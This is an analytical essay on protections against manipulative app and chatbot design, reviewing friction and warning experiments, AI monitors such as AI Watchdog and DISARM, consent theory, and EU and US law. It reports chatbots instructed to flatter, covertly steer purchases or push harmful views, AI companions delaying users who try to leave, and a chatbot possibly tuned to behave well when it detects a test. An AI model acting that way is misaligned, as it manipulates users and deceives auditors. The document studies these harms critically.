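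Waiting reduced daily use by 36% and planning reduced it by 31%, while reflection made almost no difference. The teenagers who had to wait opened the apps 59% less often but stayed 40% longer each time, so counting openings alone would exaggerate the benefit. The comparison puts reflection at a disadvantage because the reflection questions appeared only at every fifth opening, while the other interventions appeared every time. All three let people quit, and there was no group without an intervention. Still, reflection did no better than the message in the online experiment.

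A six-second wait seems well suited to countering habits. In the drift-diffusion model, extra time weakens the effect of an initial bias towards one option, and a habitual tap comes mostly from such a bias. The wait is less likely to help someone who will spend it reading a chatbot's sales pitch.

It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, analysed the records of 1,039 existing users of the one sec app, covering 13.4 weeks on average. Over time, users tried to open the restricted apps less often, but they also abandoned a smaller share of their attempts.

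The second trend could be good or bad news. Suppose someone tries to open Instagram 20 times a day, half of them out of habit, and the pause stops eight of the habitual attempts, or 40% of all attempts. If the habit weakens to five attempts a day and the pause stops four of them, the rate falls to 4 in 15, or 27%, although the pause works as well as before. If they get used to the wait instead, so that it stops only five of the ten habitual attempts, the rate falls to 25%.

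The fall in total attempts suggests that habits weakened, and some users said that they now opened apps on purpose. But another user said that after a couple of months the wait was just something they had to do to get into Instagram. About 27% of users stopped using one sec for at least two days. When they came back, their attempts were high at first but soon fell again. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* reports a small trial of prompts built into iPhones, in which people's old pattern of use began to return after a few days.

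### Judging before seeing the AI's advice

Another way to interrupt people, called cognitive forcing, is to make them think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt experts' first impressions. With AI, the simplest version is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

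In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced people's reliance on wrong AI recommendations more than explanations did. But people tended to like and trust the more effective designs less, which gives companies little reason to adopt them. Cognitive forcing also mostly helped people who enjoy thinking, and they may need it least.

Answering first may work because advice changes which answers people consider. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to give a judgement about 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with AI advice on the screen. Paying them for accuracy raised the second figure only to 7%, although they did override the advice more often. Someone who has already written "I don't know", or an answer of their own, has something to compare the advice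 with. In Vicente and Matute's diagnosis task, a first answer would usually have been right, because people working alone made very few errors.

Later tests of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among participants who get less enjoyment from thinking. In another experiment, people judged arguments better when an AI phrased its assessments as questions than when it explained its reasoning.

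Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. If the same is true of forcing, it will help little when checking is hard. Forcing also suits a diagnosis better than a shopping chat, since someone who asks which headphones to buy often has no first answer to give.

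### A monitor that barks

AI Watchdog is a program that monitors a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user about dark patterns in the chatbot's replies. When a separate AI model detects a suspicious reply, an animated dog beside the chat barks, and the program displays a message with the name of the suspected tactic and a question about the exchange.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it on 150 Americans, in five groups of 30. Participants planned a trip to Paris with a chatbot and then researched a work presentation on social media. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and used each of five tactics once per task:

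- It flattered the user.
- It described one brand or product more warmly than another.
- It claimed human experiences ("I still remember the smell of the bread").
- It slipped in a topic the user had not raised.
- It encouraged something unhealthy or risky, such as sharing client names in the presentation.

After each of these replies, the participant chose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion. They could also flag any reply that seemed manipulative.

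| Group | Followed the steered suggestions | Flagged the steered replies |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warnings that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warnings that people had to answer in writing | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the group with dismissible live warnings differed significantly from the group with no protection. Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants flagged none of the ten steered replies. Participants later rated the presence of dark patterns from 1 to 7, and the groups' ratings did not differ significantly. The average was 3.12 in the group that resisted best and 3.51 in the unprotected group. The live warnings apparently changed people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation, at least by these measures.

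The flags are weak evidence about awareness. Only the two briefed groups had learned what the tactics were, and people with live warnings had little reason to flag a reply that a warning had already marked. The ratings are harder to dismiss, because people who had seen a series of warnings about manipulation reported no more of it than people who had seen none.

The experiment had no group that talked to a chatbot without the tactics, so the share of the influence that the warnings removed is unknown. Most of the decisions were whether to accept a suggestion, and people would have accepted some of those suggestions from an honest chatbot. If they would have accepted 40%, the live warnings removed 18 of the 31.7 percentage points of influence, or 57%. If they would have accepted 60%, the warned group accepted fewer suggestions than it would have from an honest chatbot.

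One decision is easier to interpret because the chatbot favoured a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than the alternative. In the unprotected group, 50% chose it, compared with 13% of those with dismissible warnings. Even if nobody would have chosen it without steering, the warnings removed 74% of the effect (1 − 13/50). Participants could check both hotels' listings on Google, which again suggests that warnings work best when people have something to check. But each group had 30 people, so the comparison is between roughly 15 people and four.

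The groups were also too small to show that the other defences fail. Both briefed groups followed suggestions at a rate about 12 points lower than the unprotected group, and a larger experiment might well confirm that difference. The results also did not show that live warnings work better than a briefing, or that requiring a written reply made the warnings less effective. The trip to Paris was hypothetical, so participants had nothing to lose.

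### Exposing each tactic as it appears

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed monitor on 488 Americans. Each participant rated eight statements from 0 (not true) to 100 (true), chose a topic from those where their belief and confidence were lowest, and exchanged seven to ten messages about it with a chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to push them towards a harmful view, for instance by encouraging someone who asked about managing money to take big risks.

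About half of the participants used the monitor, DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice stated that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a short tutorial explained the display. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open the reply to see the relevant words highlighted, the tactic's name, how it might affect them and the hidden motive it might serve.

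People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on average, compared with 3.3 points for those with it:

reduction in belief shift = 1 − 3.3 ÷ 15.3 = 78%

This equals the share removed only if people's ratings would have stayed the same without manipulation, which Smith and colleagues did not test. The researchers steered people towards statements those people had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise a little when people rate the same statements again. DISARM removed 98% of the chatbot's effect if that rise alone added 3 points in both groups, but 66% if an honest conversation would have lowered the ratings by 3 points.

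Part of the difference may come from how people answered rather than what they believed. People who had seen a chatbot labelled manipulative may not want to admit that it persuaded them. But the effect is large and among the best results for any warning about AI persuasion.

DISARM made people more aware. They rated the chatbot's advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30 on a seven-point scale) and trusted its intentions less (3.51 against 5.02). Their intention to follow the advice fell by about half a standard deviation. Their behaviour in the chat changed less visibly. Smith and colleagues coded 1,927 messages from people using DISARM and found no resistance in 40.5% of them. Only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives, while 28.4% argued with what it said.

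People who argued more about the content moved slightly less towards the chatbot's view, whereas challenging its motives was not reliably related to which way they moved. These are correlations, and people who were hard to persuade may have argued more. They still suggest that users might benefit from being offered replies such as "What are the arguments against this?"

Unlike the banners about flattery, DISARM identified which words put pressure on people and in which direction, and its participants also had a previous belief to return to. The experiment cannot show which part mattered, because everyone in the DISARM group saw the notice, tags, explanations and summary together.

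It also gave DISARM an advantage that no real monitor would have. The chatbot had to plan each tactic before writing, and DISARM read the plan. When Smith and colleagues asked an AI model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with two human coders was only 0.01 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The coders agreed only moderately with each other. AI Watchdog did detect tactics from text, but its five tactics were simpler than DISARM's 17, and the researchers had scripted when each one would appear.

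### False alarms, habituation and interruption

Even under those conditions, AI Watchdog raised many false alarms. In the group with dismissible warnings, it missed 1.27 of the ten scripted tactics on average and barked at 4.07 of the 18 other replies:

alarms per person = 10 − 1.27 + 4.07 = 12.8

false alarms = 4.07 ÷ 12.8 = 32%

The chatbot sometimes used a tactic without being told to, but this explains few of the false alarms, because human coders found dark patterns in only about 2% of the replies meant to be neutral.

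The problem would be worse with an ordinary chatbot. Suppose one reply in 20 is manipulative and the detector's error rates stay the same. In 100 replies, it would flag about four of the five manipulative ones and 21 of the 95 others, so more than four in five alarms would be false. Users would have good reason to ignore the alarms, and those who heeded them might reject good advice. The compliance figures count only the steered suggestions, so they cannot show whether the warned group rejected good advice.

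People respond less and less to repeated warnings, even accurate ones. In 2016 Bonnie Brinton Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while they repeatedly viewed the same computer security warnings. Activity in areas involved in attention declined, though less when the warnings' appearance kept changing. Vance and colleagues later followed phone users for three weeks and found that they heeded permission warnings less over time when installing apps. Varying the warnings slowed this decline too. AI Watchdog's users saw about 13 alarms in a session of 30 to 40 minutes, and neither chatbot experiment followed people beyond one session.

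An interruption also competes with whatever the person is doing. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which people were much less likely to disregard a security message if it appeared at a less demanding moment rather than in the middle of another task. Timing is therefore a compromise, since a warning has to come close enough to the decision to be useful, but people may take it in better during a natural gap. One sec has such a gap because the user hasn't started anything yet. In the formative interviews for DISARM, some people received the first notice before they had finished reading the reply it was about, so the final version waited longer.

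Interruption might also explain why the warnings that people had to answer did no better than the ones they could dismiss. Writing a reply may take attention away from the chatbot's suggestion, and people may use the reply to justify what they already wanted to do. Poonsiriwong and colleagues offer both ideas as hypotheses because they did not measure attention or mental effort.

People may also rely too much on a monitor. In an experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, live fact-checking helped people tell true claims from false ones, but a faulty checker steered them away from accurate ones. Smith and colleagues worry that a monitor could act as a "protective honeypot", making users feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. Leaving is sometimes the safest response, but their participants had to send at least seven messages.

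### Protection without awareness

Some of these defences work without the awareness that the usual advice depends on. The delay and quit button in one sec reduced use, but its message had no detectable effect. The Danish teenagers who had to wait or plan used social media about a third less, but their ratings of their control over it did not change. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* describes a similar result for Wellspent, an app that shows a full-screen prompt when users reach a limit they have set. The app reduced time on their most problematic apps without significantly increasing their confidence that they could control their use.

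These people knew they wanted to use their phones less, and the app made it easier to act on that goal at the right moment, without their having to detect an influence or estimate its effect. AI Watchdog may have worked in a similar way. A question such as whether a hotel is worth its price can prompt someone to check the ratings again, even if they never conclude that the chatbot manipulated them. In the terms used earlier, they recompute the judgement rather than correct it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest instead that a brief warning may work through fast, shallow processing, which would make it another sub-deliberative influence.

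If so, a monitor could steer people as easily as protect them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call it "a second layer of persuasion" and argue that independent auditors should check the monitor as well as the chatbot. They also want it to run on the user's device, because it has to read every message and could learn who is easiest to influence. A headphone seller that also supplied the monitor could set it to flag a rival shop's recommendations more readily than its own, and customers who couldn't tell why they had changed their minds would be unlikely to notice.

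## Consent as a basis for governing AI influence

People who install a program such as AI Watchdog have agreed to let it influence them, even if they never notice it doing so. A shop could argue that its customers have also agreed to be steered by its chatbot, because a notice told them about it and they kept chatting. Many technology laws rely on a similar argument and treat informed consent as the user's main protection. The argument works only if people who know about an influence can refuse it.

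### What valid consent needs

Consent can permit an act that would otherwise wrong someone, such as a surgeon cutting open a patient. The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argued in 1986 that people authorise such an act only if they agree to it intentionally, with substantial understanding, and without others controlling their decision.

A shopper consents to a chatbot's steering only if four conditions hold. The shop has to provide the relevant information, such as which headphones it promotes and why. The shopper has to understand it, including how the promotion might change the chatbot's advice. The agreement has to be voluntary, so the shop can't obtain it by deception or pressure. The shopper also has to be able to refuse the steering without losing something they can't reasonably do without. A notice provides information and may help with understanding, but it can't make an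 agreement voluntary or give anyone a way to refuse.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a similar standard for personal data. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

### The argument from refusal

The case against relying on disclosure has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Consent licenses an influence only if the person can refuse it where it acts.
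2. People cannot refuse some influences there, even after disclosure.
3. So disclosure alone does not license those influences.

The first premise depends on the difference between refusing an influence and refusing a service. A shopper can close the chat, but then they lose the chatbot's help. They can stay and decline to buy the promoted pair, but by then the chatbot may have changed which pair they want. To refuse only the influence, they would have to keep the advice and still choose as they would have without the steering. If they can't, they learn about the steering from the notice but have no chance to avoid it.

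Good evidence supports the second premise in some cases. Neely's participants had too little time to use what they knew, and about half of the people who accepted that a deepfake was fake still relied on it. But people who don't refuse an influence may still be able to. Those who keep a disclosed default, for example, may be happy with it. Refusal also comes in degrees, since many warnings removed part of an influence and a few removed nearly all of it. Regulators would therefore have to check this premise for each kind of influence rather than assume it for AI persuasion in general.

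The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that disclosure can make an influence permissible only by making consent possible. Some influences need no consent. A café, for example, doesn't wrong passers-by when the smell of its coffee draws them in. The argument counts only against influences that would wrong people without their consent, and philosophers disagree about which those are.

### Hidden influence and open pressure

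In an influential 2019 analysis, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished manipulation from persuasion, which openly offers people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They defined manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Its targets can't take it into account, so they act on someone else's purposes while believing they decided for themselves. Digital services are well suited to manipulation because they collect data about each person's weaknesses and can adapt to them, and because people stop noticing technology they use every day.

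If manipulation has to be hidden, disclosure can remedy it only by showing people how the influence works on them, and most labels don't do that. The "Sponsored" labels in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop identified the promoted books but didn't reveal the chatbot's faint criticism of the others.

Other philosophers think that manipulation can happen in plain view. Michael Klenk argued in 2022 that manipulators sometimes hide their influence but never care whether it helps people see the reasons for a choice. Cass Sunstein proposed in 2015 that an influence is manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. A guilt trip fits both accounts even when its target recognises it, and so does an AI companion's complaint when its user wants to leave. On either account, disclosing an influence doesn't necessarily stop it from being manipulative.

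Experiments can't settle what "manipulation" means, but they show that a law against only hidden influence would miss some effective tactics, since many people signed up for a service under pressure they noticed and resented. Broader definitions such as Sunstein's would also cover much ordinary advertising, such as perfume adverts, because it doesn't engage people's reflection. To avoid banning such adverts, a law based on his definition would need a further test, such as whether the influence causes harm.

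### Consenting in advance

The first premise is too strong. Someone who buys a ticket for a horror film can't help jumping when a door bangs open, even if they know how the scene works. Yet the director hasn't wronged them, because they chose this beforehand. Users of the app one sec similarly agree to a delay that may annoy them the next morning. A better premise would require that people had a chance to refuse while they could deliberate, and that they can still leave once the influence has begun.

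Advance consent seems to work in these cases because people have time to decide, can leave easily and agree to specific terms. Film-goers choose before the film has had any effect on them, and they can walk out. From the title, trailer and age rating, they know roughly what will happen and for how long, whereas a shopper learns almost nothing from "we may personalise your experience".

Being able to leave protects people only if the influence doesn't affect their decision to leave. An AI companion that responds to a goodbye by trying to make the user curious doesn't meet this condition, even if the user agreed to everything else. Patients can't easily withdraw from surgery either once the anaesthetic has taken effect, but they accept this partly because a surgeon, unlike a shop's chatbot, has a professional duty to act in their interest.

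The fright from a film also mostly ends when the film does. A shopper's preference for headphones that a chatbot promoted can outlast the chat and continue until they have paid, so sales steering probably needs stricter terms. For example, a shop could offer an opt-in setting that lets its chatbot favour the most profitable models in return for a 5% discount. The setting would describe what changes, expire after a month and switch off with one tap. Few shoppers might accept, but those who did would have agreed to a specific form of influence.

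To consent to an influence in advance, people have to predict it, but they don't have to resist it when it arrives. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' study predicted their phone use well, but they had years of experience with their phones. People have no such experience of a new kind of AI persuasion, and they tend to think that persuasion mainly works on others.

### The cookie-banner precedent

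Even fair requests for consent can fail when there are too many of them. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in 2013 that people deal with too many organisations to manage their privacy with each one. He also argued that they can't judge the risk of handing over one piece of data, because the harm often comes from combining it with others later. A person who chats with several AI systems a day would face both problems when asked to consent to their influence. Each nudge might be harmless, but nobody can foresee the combined effect of hundreds.

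Cookie banners are the largest test of this approach so far. In 2019 Christine Utz and colleagues reported testing different cookie notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. More people accepted tracking when the notice offered a simple yes or no than when it asked about each category or company. Ticking boxes in advance and highlighting the accept button also made a large difference. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively consent to third-party cookies if notices listed each purpose separately and ticked nothing in advance. Many visitors ignore cookie notices altogether, so this figure doesn't show that the other 99.9% object to tracking.

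Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020) found that only 11.8% of the consent pop-ups they examined on popular British websites met minimal legal requirements. In their field experiment with 40 people, moving the reject button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. If, for example, 60% of people would accept with the button in view and 82% would accept without it, then 22 of every 82 acceptances, or about 27%, happen only because refusing takes more clicks, and the website's operator cannot tell which ones.

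Some people don't know what they have agreed to. Dominique Machuletz and Rainer Böhme (2020) showed 150 students consent dialogs with or without a highlighted "select all" button. Those who saw the button accepted cookies for more purposes and remembered their choice less accurately. They also regretted the choice more often when the researchers reminded them of it.

Removing design tricks from consent requests may not be enough. In an experiment by Paul Graßl and colleagues (2021), most people agreed to every request whether or not the design pushed them to. In a second experiment, the researchers reversed the tricks to favour privacy, and this did change people's choices. Years of consent banners may have taught people to click "accept" automatically, even when the request is clear.

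European authorities responded by regulating the banners' design. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent. France's data protection authority later fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Consent thus came to depend on rules about design, and users still had to answer a banner on every site.

Solove returned to the problem in 2024 and proposed treating most privacy consent as "murky", somewhere between real agreement and none. Murky consent would give a company only a limited licence and leave it with duties to its users, such as loyalty and avoiding unreasonable risk. This seems a sensible way to treat the shopper who keeps using the chatbot after reading a notice, because they have accepted something, but probably not everything the chatbot might do.

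### European law

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To fall under the ban, the technique must also materially distort people's behaviour, appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

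The law's preamble explicitly covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, which is the second premise of the argument from refusal. Disclosing a technique therefore doesn't automatically make it lawful. The preamble also lists psychological treatment with a patient's explicit consent as a legitimate use, which fits the case for consent in advance.

The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, first published in February 2025, are not binding. They give images flashed too quickly for conscious perception as an example of a subliminal technique, and they distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. Under the guidelines, the ban can cover an AI system that nobody intended to manipulate people, for instance if it learned the technique during training. The ban's main limit is its requirement of significant harm. A chatbot that talks a shopper into paying £10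 more for headphones probably doesn't meet it, even if it does the same to a million shoppers, though a court might view the total differently.

The same law's transparency duties rely on awareness. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and publishers must disclose deepfakes. These duties took effect in August 2026, while penalties for high-risk AI were on hold (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*). Companies that breach the duties risk fines of up to €15 million (Feleppa, 2026, *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza*). In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a bare AI notice did not measurably protect people against flattery, but people may have a right to know what they are talking to whether or not it helps them resist.

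Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) restricts design more directly, by banning online platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through their interfaces. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmark misled users about which accounts it had verified. But Article 25 excludes practices already covered by the GDPR or the EU's older consumer law, and it doesn't apply to a shop that sells only its own goods.

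The DSA also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found under this requirement that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says that constant new content can put users into an "autopilot mode". It finds TikTok's screen-time tools insufficient because they are "easy to dismiss and introduce limited friction", and criticises parental controls because parents need time and skill to set them up. The Commission wants TikTok to change its basic design, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective breaks, including at night.

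Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

Two more sets of preliminary findings followed, on the protection of minors in July and on TikTok's recommendations in November. In the November findings, the Commission objected that the feed shows people more of whatever they interact with, even when that is content about sadness or body image. Officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*.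 Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, expects consequences for other large platforms with similar feeds. None of these findings is final, and TikTok can still contest them. The Commission's firmest result on addictive design so far came in 2024, when TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a programme that rewarded users for watching videos.

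### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament had called for legislation on addictive design in December 2023. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) stresses that the Act is still only a proposal and that Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. The Act would apply 12 months after entering into force.

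Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Unlike the DSA's ban, it would cover every trader with an online interface. An annex lists ten practices that would always be illegal, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Where companies obeyed the law, shoppers would no longer have to guess whether "only 2 left" is true. The Commission could add practices to the list without a new law. A separate article would ban designs that undermine compliance.

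The proposal treats addictive design differently. Article 17 mostly requires companies to let adults switch off features such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some AI interactions. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly out of concern about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, compares the result to cookie banners and worries that companies will use the off switch to defend manipulation.

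The Commission's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, replied that many adults like these features. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, reports that she cited streaks for exercise or language learning and promised that the off switch would have to be very visible. A separate proposal from September 2026, the EU Kids Act, would ban such features for children.

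An off switch comes closer than a warning to giving people the easy exit that consent requires. But it helps only people who think to use it, and habit makes them less likely to. It may help more if it is offered before a session starts, when people have time to think, than if it is deep in a settings menu or on screen during an absorbing video.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Under that definition, an AI companion that delays a user who is trying to leave could be breaking consumer law even if it sells nothing in the extra time.

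The proposed Digital Fairness Act would regulate loot boxes, which offer video game players a random reward for money. Companies would have to disclose the odds and let any player disable loot boxes, and they could not sell them to minors. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, objects that vulnerable adults get no equivalent ban. The proposal does protect them from harmful personalised prices, but only where the company knows with reasonable certainty that a customer is vulnerable, and it doesn't have to find out.

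### American state laws

American states have relied more on notices. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, they must also remind users known to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Some provisions go beyond awareness, such as those requiring companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and allowing people harmed by a violation to sue. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards designed to increase engagement, but legislators removed that part.

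New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires a similar procedure for self-harm. It also requires telling users, at the start of a conversation and every three hours, that they aren't talking to a human. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed that social media platforms disable some AI chatbot features for children.

Several states have also passed laws requiring health warnings on social media. Minnesota's takes effect in July 2026 and California's in January 2027, and New York passed one in December 2025. California's warning will appear when a minor first opens a platform each day, again after three hours of use, and then hourly. Minors can dismiss the first warning, but the later ones stay on screen for 30 seconds. Short delays worked well in the experiments on phone use, so the 30-second delay may have more effect than the warning's text.

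| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main form of protection |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: manipulative techniques | Applies since February 2025 | Restricts design |
| AI Act: AI and deepfake disclosure | Applies since August 2026 | Awareness |
| Digital Services Act | Applies; TikTok findings preliminary | Restricts design |
| Digital Fairness Act: dark patterns | Proposal | Restricts design |
| Digital Fairness Act: addictive features | Proposal | Off switch for adults |
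| California's SB 243 | In effect since January 2026 | Mostly awareness |
| New York's companion law | In effect since November 2025 | Mostly awareness |
| State laws on social media warnings | Start dates vary | Awareness, with some enforced delay |

### Alternatives to consent

A design duty makes the company responsible for an influence whether or not users have noticed it. The case for such a duty is strongest for practices with no honest use, such as fake countdowns and hidden cancel buttons, because users lose nothing when these are banned. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement, which suggests that companies will replace banned designs with new ones. A general prohibition would matter more for AI than for websites, because a fixed list of banned designs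 can't cover every sales pitch from a chatbot that writes a different one for each customer.

Protective defaults leave the choice with users but change what happens if they do nothing. Suppose half of 100 users want autoplay, and one in ten people change a setting that doesn't suit them. Then 45 people end up with the wrong setting whether autoplay starts on or off, but the harm may differ. Someone who wants autoplay and doesn't have it must tap once for each video, while someone who has it against their wishes may spend an evening watching videos they hadn't planned to watch. The company also has good reason to tell users how to turn autoplay on, and very little reason to tell them how to turn it off. Both points favour starting with it off.

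Domínguez de Olazábal reports that, in the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. People who answer such consultations are not typical users, and the figure excludes respondents who opposed any action.

A third approach would require companies to measure how much their systems steer people. A shop with four comparable pairs of headphones could choose at random which pair its chatbot promotes to each customer. If promotion had no effect, customers would pick the promoted pair about 25% of the time. If they picked it 50% of the time, the promotion would have added 25 percentage points, whether or not anyone noticed. This is essentially how Salvi and colleagues measured their bookshop chatbot's influence. Companies already run such experiments to increase sales.

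A regulator would still have to decide how much steering is too much, because all selling has some effect. It would also need independent testers. According to the Commission, TikTok had identified some of the problems with its recommendations in its own risk assessments but failed to analyse them properly. A company could also tune a chatbot to behave well when it detects a test.

Duties of loyalty address the conflict of interest directly. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that companies holding people's data should owe them duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later developed a duty of loyalty for privacy law, under which a company may not use people's data or design its technology in ways that conflict with their best interests. This duty suits AI assistants particularly well because people ask them for advice they can't easily check.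 It would also protect chatbot users in the way that professional duties protect surgical patients, who can't back out during an operation.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company whose profits depend on advertising can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. A vague duty of loyalty might then make the company look respectable without changing what it does. The duty would need specific rules, such as a ban on ranking products by commission in a chatbot presented as an impartial adviser. A shop might reasonably owe its chatbot's users less if it doesn't present the chatbot as impartial.

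### Objections to restricting design

Paternalism is a serious objection to banning features that people enjoy. A language learner who values their streak loses something if the law bans streaks. The objection is much weaker against protective defaults, which still allow the streak, and has almost no force against a ban on obstruction, which makes it easier for people to do what they already want. Many people also want restraint, like the participants who kept Allcott and colleagues' time limits without being paid to.

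Restrictions also cost money. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) argues that the Digital Fairness Act must balance consumer protection against competitiveness. The Commission estimates that its proposal would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time. That figure comes from the institution proposing the law and depends heavily on the value assigned to an hour of scrolling. Small shops would find it harder than TikTok to afford redesigns or tests, so it might make sense to start a testing duty with the largest services.

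According to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the Commission that existing law already covers these harms. They are partly right, since much deceptive design was already illegal in the EU. But regulators had to prove case by case that each design was unfair, and such designs spread anyway. This is a fair argument for clearer rules and better enforcement.

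In the United States, design rules may also conflict with freedom of speech. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that a platform's choice of which posts to show can be protected expression, but it left open how this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Requiring notices may carry similar legal risk, because it forces companies to speak. In late 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked a Colorado law that required platforms to warn young users about social media. Earlier that autumn, an appeals court had declined to block most of California's limits on addictive feeds for minors, but blocked a rule on hiding "like" counts. A legislature that chooses notices over design rules to avoid a constitutional challenge may therefore gain little.

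Experiments show that dark patterns have large effects on what people accept, which is a reason to act in itself because people end up with things they would otherwise have refused. The evidence that particular features of feeds damage people's health is weaker, and there is very little evidence on the long-term effects of AI companions. These differences in evidence support firm bans on obstruction and deception, and more easily reversible measures, such as defaults, for features whose harm is uncertain.

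But a legislature that demands proof before it restricts a design should hold notices to the same standard. Grummon's team has not yet tested whether its health warnings reduce social media use, and the three-hour reminders in California and New York resemble the break reminders that did little on TikTok. The legislature could at least require companies to measure whether their notices change what users do.
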